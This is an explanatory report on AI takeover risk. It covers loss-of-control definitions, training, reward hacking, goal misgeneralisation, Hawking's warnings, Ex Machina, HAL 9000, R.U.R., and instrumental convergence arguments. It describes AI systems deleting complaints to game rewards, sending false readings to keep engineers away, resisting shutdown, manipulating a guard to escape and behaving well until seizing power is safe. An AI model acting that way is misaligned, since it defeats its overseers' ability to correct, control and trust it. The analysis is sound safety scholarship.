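# Could a more capable AI take control of humans through faulty programming or bad intent of its own?

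## What the question means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over decisions that matter to humanity and people cannot take it back. Novelists and playwrights have imagined this since the nineteenth century, and scientists have discussed it as a practical possibility since the first computers. They usually attribute it either to mistakes people make in building the machine or to hostile goals the machine develops.

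Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the rival meanings of "AI alignment", trace the worry back at least to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 BBC radio talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" and "take control". The American mathematician Norbert Wiener approached the worry from engineering. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines may act too fast for anyone to step in, so people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

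Writers differ on how much more capable than people such a machine would have to be. Many have in mind a superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs. Wiener thought speed alone could make a machine dangerous, even if it did not exceed human intelligence, because it would finish its task before its owners understood what was happening.

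### Takeover, damage and misuse

Policy documents mostly use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses it for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions are far looser. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of them, including one from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, under which a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" counts as a loss of control. Read literally, this would include a chatbot that answers in French when asked for German.

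Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research scored twelve scenarios from the literature on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They call an event a "deviation" if people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps only with great effort or expense. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and their example is human extinction.

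In this report, whether an event counts as a takeover depends above all on whether the AI's control lasts. If an AI system wiped the records of every bank in a country, the harm would be enormous. But if engineers switched the system off that evening and spent a year restoring the records, people would have stayed in charge throughout, so it would not be a takeover. A takeover also need not kill anyone, since it would include a population living comfortably under AI systems that it could neither overrule nor remove.

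Misuse of AI by people is a separate risk. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, a news report on the warnings of September 2026, Veiga (2026) divided doomsday scenarios into those in which a superintelligence controls people and those in which a rogue state or other bad actor uses AI against them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make the same distinction in *Misalignment or misuse?* They point out that an AI must disobey people to take over, while a dictator who wants to rule through AI needs it to obey him. Progress in making systems obedient can therefore lower the risk of takeover but raise the risk of tyranny. Misuse can also lead to takeover. Someone might deliberately order a system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe it deserves freedom. This becomes a takeover once nobody, including the person who gave the order, can regain control of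 the system.

People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. The judges and editors no longer steer their institutions properly, and no other person or machine does either. Gradual dependence on AI is harder to classify. If people hand over decisions one by one until they can no longer take them back, the outcome fits the definition of takeover, even though neither a fault nor a hostile aim caused it.

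### How developers make a model

When ordinary software misbehaves, the cause is usually a mistake in the instructions a programmer wrote. Current AI systems are built around a model, which is a network of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is a number. Developers write a training procedure to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output improves by some measure.

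Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. The model predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the true continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing. If it has seen enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry, it can produce more of it. It also learns to write like a swindler, a tyrant or the murderous computer in a science-fiction novel, because the text includes their words too.

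Developers then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. For instance, they might train it on well-written answers to questions so that it answers a question, where it might otherwise have continued with more questions like it. A hospital supplier might use a large collection of X-ray images.

Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This score, called the reward, stands in for what the developers want. It may come from people who judge the model's answers, though in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answers directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a cautious view on which the reward is only the signal that changes the weights. This view leaves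 open whether the model ends up aiming at the reward, at something else or at nothing.

Finally, developers surround the model with ordinary code, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content, and connections to other programs. The model becomes an agent when it has tools, such as a browser or a command line, and can act over many steps. Programmers write the surrounding code line by line, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from training, and developers cannot fully predict it.

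### What "defective programming" can mean

An AI agent running the pumps at a waterworks, for example, can go wrong in at least three ways, only one of which is a programming error in the everyday sense.

The simplest case is a bug in the ordinary code. A short program between the agent and the pumps should refuse any order to raise the pressure above a safe limit. Its programmer has typed a "less than" sign instead of a "greater than" sign, so the program blocks the safe orders and passes the dangerous ones. The model itself may have no fault. An engineer who finds the line can repair it in a minute, and testing has a fair chance of finding it because nothing is trying to hide it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a strategy paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, says more generally that standard safety engineering can drastically reduce the risk from AI mistakes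 where there is no adversary.

The code can also be sound while the objective is badly chosen. The waterworks wants satisfied customers, so during training it rewards the agent for every day without a complaint. The agent also handles the company's messages, and it learns to delete complaints before anyone counts them. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Wiener described an earlier example, in which a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity until the owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles. Real models do this too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback rewarded AI systems for convincing human evaluators that their answers were right. This made the systems more convincing without making them right more often.

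The remaining kind of defect can occur even when both the code and the objective are correct. Suppose the waterworks rewards its agent for clean water and measures cleanliness accurately, but all the clean water during training comes from the northern reservoir. The agent learns to draw from that reservoir. When algae later poison it, the agent keeps drawing from it, skilfully rerouting the flow around every blocked pipe. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed it in several working systems and stressed that the learned program pursues the undesired goal competently. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent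 ignored it and went to the old spot.

A wrong lesson is also the hardest of these defects to catch beforehand. Anyone who reads the code can see the reversed sign, and a careful reader might notice the problem with rewarding silence. But throughout training, an agent that has learned "draw from the north" behaves exactly like one that has learned "supply clean water".

Researchers use the word misalignment when a system's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. The agent that deletes complaints and the one that clings to the northern reservoir are both misaligned. The agent behind the reversed sign is not necessarily misaligned. Stix and colleagues would call its case a "pure malfunction", and they expect that such malfunctions might still occur even if somebody solved alignment completely.

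People use "misaligned" in several senses, so we can learn little about the risk of takeover just from a report that a model is misaligned. Jha and colleagues note that many engineers call a model misaligned whenever it falls short at a task, for example by making up a fact. They separate harms from incompetence, where a system does its job badly, from harms of misdirected competence, where it is good at something nobody wanted. Fear of takeover belongs entirely to the second group, because a system would have to be competent to take control. An incompetent system may well still cause serious harm, such as flooding a town by running its waterworks badly.

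### What "bad intent" can mean

This report describes a machine's intent in terms of goals. A system has a goal if it steers towards an outcome and finds another way when the first is blocked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that even current systems have goals in a sense like this, and that companies have strong incentives to build agents that pursue goals.

Most films about AI show malice. A malicious system would harm people for the sake of harming them, as if the waterworks agent poisoned the water supply to make the town suffer.

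An AI can have a goal that conflicts with ours without having any such wish. Suppose engineers notice the algae in the northern reservoir and close the main valve by hand. If the agent can plan, it will treat both the closed valve and the engineers as obstacles. It might open a bypass at night or report false readings so that the engineers stay at home, though it bears them no ill will. The argument for takeover that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend requires only that a system has a goal different from what its designers wanted and is powerful enough to get its way.

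The third possibility is a hostile character that a model acts out. A language model learns from its training text to speak and act as many characters, or personas, and some of them are villains. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended that, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. It would be rash to infer a settled plan from them. But the more tools a model has, the less it matters whether it is only playing a villain. An agent with access to email and a command line might carry out the threat in character, whereas a chatbot without tools can only type it.

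None of the three requires the system to be conscious, though whether it is conscious is a real question. Even malice here is a matter of which outcomes a system selects, and it could select harmful ones without feeling hatred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the abilities that would matter for loss of control, including deception, purely by a system's outputs and their effects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise says that a completely unconscious system could be dangerous if it can tell when people are watching it and adapt its behaviour.

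Faulty programming and bad intent can therefore overlap. The agent that fights its engineers for the northern reservoir is defective because it learned the wrong lesson, and it also has a goal that conflicts with theirs. Much of the public argument comes from people describing that same machine in different terms.

The rest of the disagreement is about what a highly capable system would do, and there are three main positions. Some people think a capable enough system with the wrong goal would take control, because control is useful for reaching almost any goal. Others reply that it would not want to rule, because a system can be intelligent without wanting power. Still others think the real danger is systems that people build badly, test too little and trust too much.

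## How Hawking and Ex Machina described the danger

The physicist Stephen Hawking and the film director Alex Garland presented two of the best-known recent versions of the old fear that AI could take control of humans. Hawking repeated his warning in articles, interviews and speeches from 2014 until his death in 2018. Garland's film *Ex Machina*, about a robot that kills its maker and escapes, opened in Britain in January 2015. Many viewers saw it as a story about an evil machine, but Garland meant it largely as a defence of the machine.

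### Hawking's warnings in 2014 and 2015

In May 2014, while the Hollywood film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Hawking published an article titled *Stephen Hawking* in The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no physical law stops particles from computing better than they do in a human brain, so machine intelligence need not stop at our level. A machine beyond that level could improve its own design again and again, as the mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Hawking and his co-authors imagined such machines outsmarting financial markets, manipulating political leaders and inventing weapons that people cannot understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can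 control it at all.

Hawking gave his best-known warning that December, in response to a question about his speech equipment. He had motor neurone disease and was testing new software that learned his habits and suggested his next word. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he called such primitive AI very useful but said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

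This argument is about speed, and it includes no reason why a faster machine would want to harm or govern people. A machine could beat people in every contest without ruling them. The BBC also spoke to Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a good while. He admitted that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help, ignore or destroy us.

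A month later Hawking signed a much milder open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended research to make AI robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction or takeover. Tegmark, who circulated it, wanted common ground between researchers who feared superintelligence and others who thought the press had exaggerated the danger.

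The research document attached to the letter more openly raises the possibility that people might lose control to superintelligences that do not act as humans wish. It also lists questions an engineer should ask: did I build the system right, did I build the right system, and if I built it wrong, can I still fix it? The reversed sign at the waterworks is an example of building the system wrongly, while rewarding the agent for a lack of complaints is an example of building the wrong system. Takeover becomes possible only when the engineer can no longer fix the system.

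### "Malice" and "competence"

In October 2015 Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, and Tegmark (2015) republished the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. One question came from a teacher of AI who regularly had "The Terminator Conversation", as the teacher called it, with students. The teacher told them that the media had overblown the danger, and that the real problem was that AI, like any complex code nobody fully understands, behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. In the teacher's view, such software has no motives and merely optimises a function that people wrote.

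Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the matter. The real risk, he replied, "isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and we would be in trouble if those goals did not match ours. He compared us to ants living in an area to be flooded for a hydroelectric project. The person in charge probably does not hate ants, but the ants will drown anyway.

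Hawking's account is consistent with nearly everything the teacher said. The machine he described needs no feelings or evil character, and its goal could be a function that people wrote. He denied only that this makes the machine safe. His worry is what Jha and colleagues call misdirected competence.

Hawking's anthill comparison assumes that the engineer gives the ants no weight. If he cared about them even slightly, he could have someone move the nest, which would cost almost nothing compared with the dam. The comparison therefore fits a machine that is wholly indifferent to people better than one whose values are roughly right but a little off. It also assumes that the engineer is already in charge and that the ants cannot object or interfere, which is the imbalance of power that an AI takeover would first have to produce.

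He therefore left open how the machine would come to be in charge. People might put it in charge, or it might take control against their will, and each case would call for different precautions. He also did not explain why its goals would differ from ours. Unlike the ants, who did not design the engineer, people design AI systems and can test and correct them for at least some time before the systems become powerful. Nor did he explain why a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would misunderstand their wishes. It might understand those wishes perfectly and still pursue something else, much as an expert on ants can build a dam that floods an anthill, but that would leave unexplained how the machine acquired its other goal.

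A biologist objected to Hawking that living things compete for resources because evolution selected them for reproducing, and that there was no reason to expect the same of AI. Hawking agreed that people should not assume an AI will have the goals of an evolved creature, since a designed one could in principle have any goal. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and added that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve its other goals. He gave another questioner almost the same answer, word for word. His argument explains why an AI might want resources that humans use, but not how it would get them.

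Hawking later used a phrase that sounds closer to the villain of the films. When he opened a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, he warned that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours, according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He used the phrase again in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (Hawking, 2018), the chapter on AI in his posthumous last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, a few paragraphs before the passage about ants.

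The two passages are compatible if a "will" is just a goal and "conflict" just means that the goals are incompatible. Yet a will that an AI develops seems to come from the machine itself, while the ants would drown even if people had typed in the goal. Hawking never said which he meant. He may not have noticed the difference, because much of the chapter consists of his earlier statements, joined with small changes. For example, in 2014 he and his co-authors imagined machines developing weapons we couldn't understand, and in the book the machines might subdue us with them.

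At the end of the chapter, Hawking asked why people could not simply pull the plug, and answered with a joke. People ask a computer whether there is a God. The computer replies, "There is now," and fuses the plug. The question deserved an argument, because much of the case that AI could take control depends on the answer.

### What happens in Ex Machina

*Ex Machina* (2014) is almost entirely about one attempt to keep a machine isolated from the world. Caleb, a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week at the remote home of its founder, Nathan. Nathan has built a robot called Ava, with a woman's face and a partly transparent body, and keeps her in a locked apartment with glass walls. He asks Caleb to give her a Turing test, in which an examiner tries to tell an unseen machine from a person by conversation alone.

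Caleb objects that he can see Ava is a machine. Nathan replies that they are past that, because she would easily pass if Caleb only heard her voice. He says the real test is to show Caleb that she is a robot and see whether he still feels she is conscious. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who advised Garland, liked this idea so much that he named it the Garland test and opened a paper, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015), with Nathan's line. Chatbots now pass something like this test every day. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) observes that language models can make users feel strongly connected to a human-like entity even when they know it is artificial.

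But Nathan has another test in mind. Over several conversations, Ava flirts with Caleb. She also causes power cuts, by reversing the current through her charging plates. The cuts disable Nathan's cameras, and during them she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb learns that Nathan intends to wipe Ava's memory when he builds the next model. He also finds recordings of earlier robots, one of which keeps asking why Nathan won't let her out. He decides to help Ava escape.

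Nathan then tells Caleb that this was the experiment. He had used Caleb's search history to pick him as a decent man with no family and no girlfriend. Ava was "a rat in a maze" with one way out, and to escape she had to understand Caleb and use him. But Caleb had guessed that Nathan was watching. The day before, while Nathan was drunk, Caleb had reprogrammed the doors to open in a power cut instead of locking.

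Ava walks out of her room, and Nathan orders her back. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she goes. He says yes, and she attacks him. He breaks off her forearm. Kyoko, a robot he keeps as a servant, then stabs him in the back, and Ava kills him. Kyoko is left broken on the floor. Ava repairs herself with parts and skin from the older robots, asks Caleb to stay where he is, and leaves with Nathan's key card. The door locks behind her, trapping Caleb inside as he shouts. She takes the helicopter meant for him and goes to a busy city crossing, as she had told him she would like to do.

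In Ex Machina, two men lose control of one machine, Ava, and it disappears into a crowd, which falls short of a takeover. Nathan predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossil skeletons, but he expects the breakthrough to come from the model after Ava, and he dies before he can build it.

### Is Ava defective, malicious or a prisoner?

Ava has no obvious defect. Nathan set a test that only a skilled manipulator could pass, and Ava is one. The building's security is flawed because it depends on a power supply that Ava can interrupt and on software that a guest can rewrite. In the terms of the open letter's research document, Nathan built the robot correctly, but it was the wrong robot to build, and he could not fix it in time.

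The evidence for malice is better. Near the end Ava asks Nathan whether it is strange "to have made something that hates you". But her hostility is directed at Nathan, and for understandable reasons. He has kept her in a cell and torn up her drawing, and he plans to erase her. She never expresses any wish to harm or rule people in general.

Most of Ava's behaviour makes sense if she is a prisoner. She asks Caleb what will happen if she fails his test, and whether anyone tests him and might switch him off. When he says no, she asks why anyone should do it to her, and he has no good answer. A human captive who did what Ava did to Nathan might well plead self-defence.

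Caleb's fate is hard to fit with this reading, because he was on Ava's side and had taken a serious risk for her. Perhaps she locks him in because he is the only living person who knows what she is, but the film never explains why. He is the closest thing in the story to Hawking's ants, since Ava shows no hatred of him and he is no longer useful to her.

Shanahan thought this uncertainty was one of the film's great strengths. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), he asked whether Ava is a machine that has "gone horribly wrong" or a person who understandably turned to violence to save herself. The script had suggested she was a machine. It showed her conversation with the helicopter pilot from her point of view, with waveforms and facial-recognition data in place of a man talking. Garland filmed this but cut it. He explained in Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed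 the Ex Machina Ending* (2020) that people already assumed she was a cold, bad robot, and the shot would have confirmed it.

Shanahan objected to a shot in which Ava smiles to herself on her way out, because he found it too human. Garland kept the shot, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman in AI Podcast Clips' *Ava's Smile* that its human quality was the point. Ava has nobody to fool because nobody is watching her, so he saw the smile as the film's best evidence that she has an inner life. He thought audiences had perhaps taken it for gloating.

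### What Garland said he meant

Garland told Fridman that Ava is good. In *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions*, Tasha Robinson (2015) asked him where the hope was in what looked like a horror film. He replied that "the horror is with people" and hoped that AIs might be more reasonable than we are. He thought much of the anxiety about AI was really anxiety about technology companies. In NPR's *More Fear Of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence In 'Ex Machina'*, he said that we don't understand our phones and laptops, but they seem to understand a lot about us. Nathan represents that worry in the film, since he taught Ava facial expressions by secretly switching on the cameras and microphones of the world's phones.

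The idea for the film came from an argument between Garland and a friend interested in neuroscience, who held that no machine could ever be conscious. Garland disliked that conclusion and started reading, which led him to Shanahan's book *Embodiment and the Inner Life*. As he described it in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, Shanahan proposed to treat consciousness as something physical until he ran into a wall of metaphysics, which he did not expect to happen. Shanahan said the script was about 95% finished when he saw it and that he corrected only a few phrases. He hoped the film had taken one idea from his book, which draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The idea is that we find ourselves treating other people as conscious without first working out that they are, and this is what happens to Caleb. Shanahan also wrote the computer code visible on Caleb's screen,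 which prints the book's ISBN when run.

Shanahan signed the open letter of January 2015, but Garland had doubts about it. He accepted that AI systems should do what we want, "provided they're not self-aware". He thought a sentient AI would have rights and its makers shouldn't try to control it.

Garland and Hawking disagreed about values more than facts here. In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film 'Ex Machina'*, Garland called AI potentially dangerous, compared it to nuclear power and expected people to need checks and balances. He also thought that AIs might outlast us. But where Hawking feared that machines would supersede humanity, Garland compared them to children, whom parents hope will outlive them, and asked Robinson what the threat was. That comparison is comforting only if the children treat their parents decently, and Garland's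 own film ends with Caleb behind a locked door. Garland's defence is that a creature without empathy for you may still have empathy for others, as Ava perhaps does for Kyoko, though that would not help Caleb.

Garland suggested a source of hostility that Hawking's statements don't mention. Asked what Ava would do as president of the United States, he doubted that she would be a great one. He said that nothing in the way she was built inclined her to be bad, but that humans had introduced her to the world by imprisoning her. On this view, a machine with no programming error or evil nature can learn bad intent from how its makers behave. This is a guess about a fictional robot, and only experiments on real models can show whether training does anything similar.

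### HAL 9000 and the robots of R.U.R.

Two older works are purer examples of a faulty machine and a machine revolt. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL wrongly reports a fault in a part, and the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting HAL. It learns of the plan by reading their lips, then kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation before the survivor shuts it down.

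Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, explained the cause more fully in his novel of the same name. HAL's builders designed it to handle information without distortion or concealment. Its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the astronauts it worked with. It could not do both, and it began to make mistakes. The mistakes led to the plan to disconnect it, and HAL killed to prevent that, though Clarke specified that it felt no rancour. Killing the crew would also end the conflict between its orders, because nobody would be left to deceive.

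Hawking called HAL "malfunctioning", which fairly describes the result, but the people who gave the orders made the decisive mistake, even though each order was reasonable on its own. Garland considered HAL neutral, a machine with a mission to complete. He compared it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. Garland noted that when HAL tells the last astronaut it is afraid, it may feel fear or it may have picked the words most likely to stop him.

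*R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, an island factory makes artificial workers and sells them everywhere. The workers eventually rise up and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Their takeover is complete and intentional. Their leader, Radius, wants to have no master and to rule over people.

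The revolt of Čapek's robots has an engineering cause. Helena, the factory director's wife, pities the robots and persuades one of the factory's scientists to make them more like humans. She hopes they will then understand people and not hate them, but the change makes them capable of resentment. Helena means well but doesn't think through the consequences. The disaster therefore comes from both bad design and the robots' own bad intent.

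### What fiction gets wrong and right

The usual complaint about such stories is that their machines are essentially human. In *Ex Machina* (Conscious Entities, 2015), a philosophy of mind blogger complained that even serious films use robots as "another kind of human", though he thought Garland's film had a pretty good grasp of the issues. Shanahan gave a practical reason on the Y Combinator podcast, saying that a story works better if the AI is bad, has a body and resembles us. Real AI need not have any of these features, and a self-driving car is already a kind of robot.

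A human face also lets a film skip the hardest step in the argument, which is explaining why an AI would want to escape. Viewers accept that Ava wants to get out because anyone in a cell would. For a real system, someone has to explain where that wish comes from, and the biologist was asking Hawking to do so. Garland was aware of the problem, and called people "empathy machines" who suspect their own computers of malice when those computers malfunction.

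Fiction can also lead people to underestimate the danger. Hawking and his co-authors worried in 2014 that a film like *Transcendence* would tempt people to dismiss intelligent machines as mere science fiction. The Reddit teacher's students had the Terminator in mind, and it is easy to refute that scenario and then stop thinking. These stories may also affect AI more directly, since language models learn from them along with everything else, and researchers have begun to test what the models pick up.

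The storytellers got some practical points right. Ava escapes by persuading a person with access to change the locks, so the security of the house depends on how persuasive she is. She also arranges moments when she believes nobody is watching, and behaves differently during them. Nathan's hidden camera catches her, but too late, because he had assumed he would find out before anybody acted. HAL becomes lethal only when the crew plan to switch it off. In *R.U.R.*, the factory keeps selling robots because the whole world wants to buy them.

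Isaac Asimov's stories are also more relevant today than their reputation as a recipe for safe machines suggests. His Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to protect humans from harm, to obey them, and to preserve itself, in that order of priority. When a listener asked why Ava had no such laws, Shanahan pointed out that Asimov wrote them to produce good plots, which depend on the laws being hard to interpret. Ava, for example, might have reasoned that she counted as human. Shanahan added in 2017 that nobody knew how to make an AI that could even understand the laws. Current language models can discuss the laws and their loopholes at length, but developers still cannot guarantee that a model will obey a rule it understands. That problem is much closer to the trouble Asimov's robots caused than an inability to understand the laws would be.

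## The case that a smarter system with the wrong goal would take control

The argument that AI would take control of humans starts from the idea that a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. Its supporters think a very capable system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gain power. They do not expect it to turn evil, but they say developers do not yet know how to make sure it has the goal they intended.

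### Why a clever machine could have a foolish goal

The case starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

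Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so a highly intelligent system with the goal of counting sand will count it very efficiently. Many people find this hard to believe because they expect a brilliant mind to notice that counting sand is pointless. The system may have learned that people consider it a waste of time, but that will change its behaviour only if its goals already give weight to what people think. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a simpler example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). If a machine is programmed to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing rather than lead it to prefer winning.

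Some philosophers think there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them. Bostrom replies that even if they are right, a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths. A philosopher might call that system irrational, but it would be no less powerful. Hawking's machine could likewise understand our wishes perfectly without having the goal of fulfilling them.

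However, the thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely a superintelligence is to have a bad goal. It allows for a superintelligence that cares deeply about human welfare. Bostrom suspects such a machine would be harder to build than one that only calculates the decimals of pi, but that is a separate claim about engineering. Intelligence and good goals might also tend to go together in practice, for instance because developers refuse to release intelligent systems with bad goals.

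### Why different goals lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the work behind Hawking's remark about survival and resources, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system can be harmful even if its goal is harmless. His example was a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, he said that without very careful design the robot would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

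He argues that a chess-playing robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess, which is a terrible result by its own standard. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since it would play less chess if someone changed that goal to draughts. It has a reason to improve its algorithm, which would help in every later game, and to get more computing power, which would help it find better moves. The goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who owns the computers.

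Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He doubted that simple barriers would be enough. If designers block the robot from rewriting its own code, it will treat the block as another problem to solve, and might write a second program to do the forbidden computation. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his Self-Aware Systems website, he reduced each drive to a single conditional. For example, if more resources would help you play better chess, you should try to get more resources. A robot that already plays as well as its goal requires does not have this reason to seek more.

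Bostrom generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file a tax return, but nearly everyone has reason to file one, because the trouble from not filing would interfere with their other goals. A machine could likewise seek power because it is useful for its goals, without having any urge for it.

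Giving an AI a small goal may not keep it from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI has no other goal and checking uses up nothing it values, it has no reason to stop.

Bostrom qualified this argument in several ways that popular versions often leave out. An AI that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent may change its own goals, for instance so that others can trust it as a partner. If it can't easily turn raw materials into something useful, it may have little reason to gather more of them. And if it has rivals of similar strength, its reasons to expand become complicated in ways that, he admits, nobody fully understands. The case for unlimited expansion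 is therefore stronger for a superintelligence that no longer faces serious opposition than for one that still does.

Even so, the argument makes good behaviour weaker evidence that an AI is safe. An AI built to calculate pi has reason to be helpful while it depends on people to run its computers. If it later expects to calculate more digits without people than with them, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after its release, because an open attempt to gain power would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught.

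### Russell's cure for cancer

Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors in 2014, gave an example with a much nobler goal in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. Thorstad (2026) quotes the example in full in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper critical of the argument.

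The system has made no mistake about medicine, but its objective includes a cure and a deadline and leaves out the people who would have to go through the trials, so it gives their suffering no weight. The badly chosen objective then combines with instrumental convergence. Almost everyone would try to stop such an experiment, so to complete the trials, the system first has to make sure that nobody can interfere.

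The example is less convincing as a prediction because it assumes that the system takes one sentence as its entire purpose. A current language model can easily infer that the person who asked for a cure did not want this outcome. Orthogonality suggests that a system might understand this and still not act on it. In that case, the danger comes from whatever goal the system acquired in training, much more than from the wording of the request.

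### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He broke the argument into premises so that people could see where they disagreed. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a fairly accurate model of what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

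Such a system need not be a superintelligence, since it may be better than people at only some tasks. Carlsmith also does not assume a sudden leap in ability or a single AI that rules the world. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless today even though no single person or institution rules the world.

He thinks the danger differs from that of other technology because a planning system with the wrong goal would resist correction and work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

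Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. He then multiplied them:

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
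| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. His figure for takeover itself is 5.4%, because the fifth premise already describes a takeover and the last only adds a judgement about how bad it would be. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

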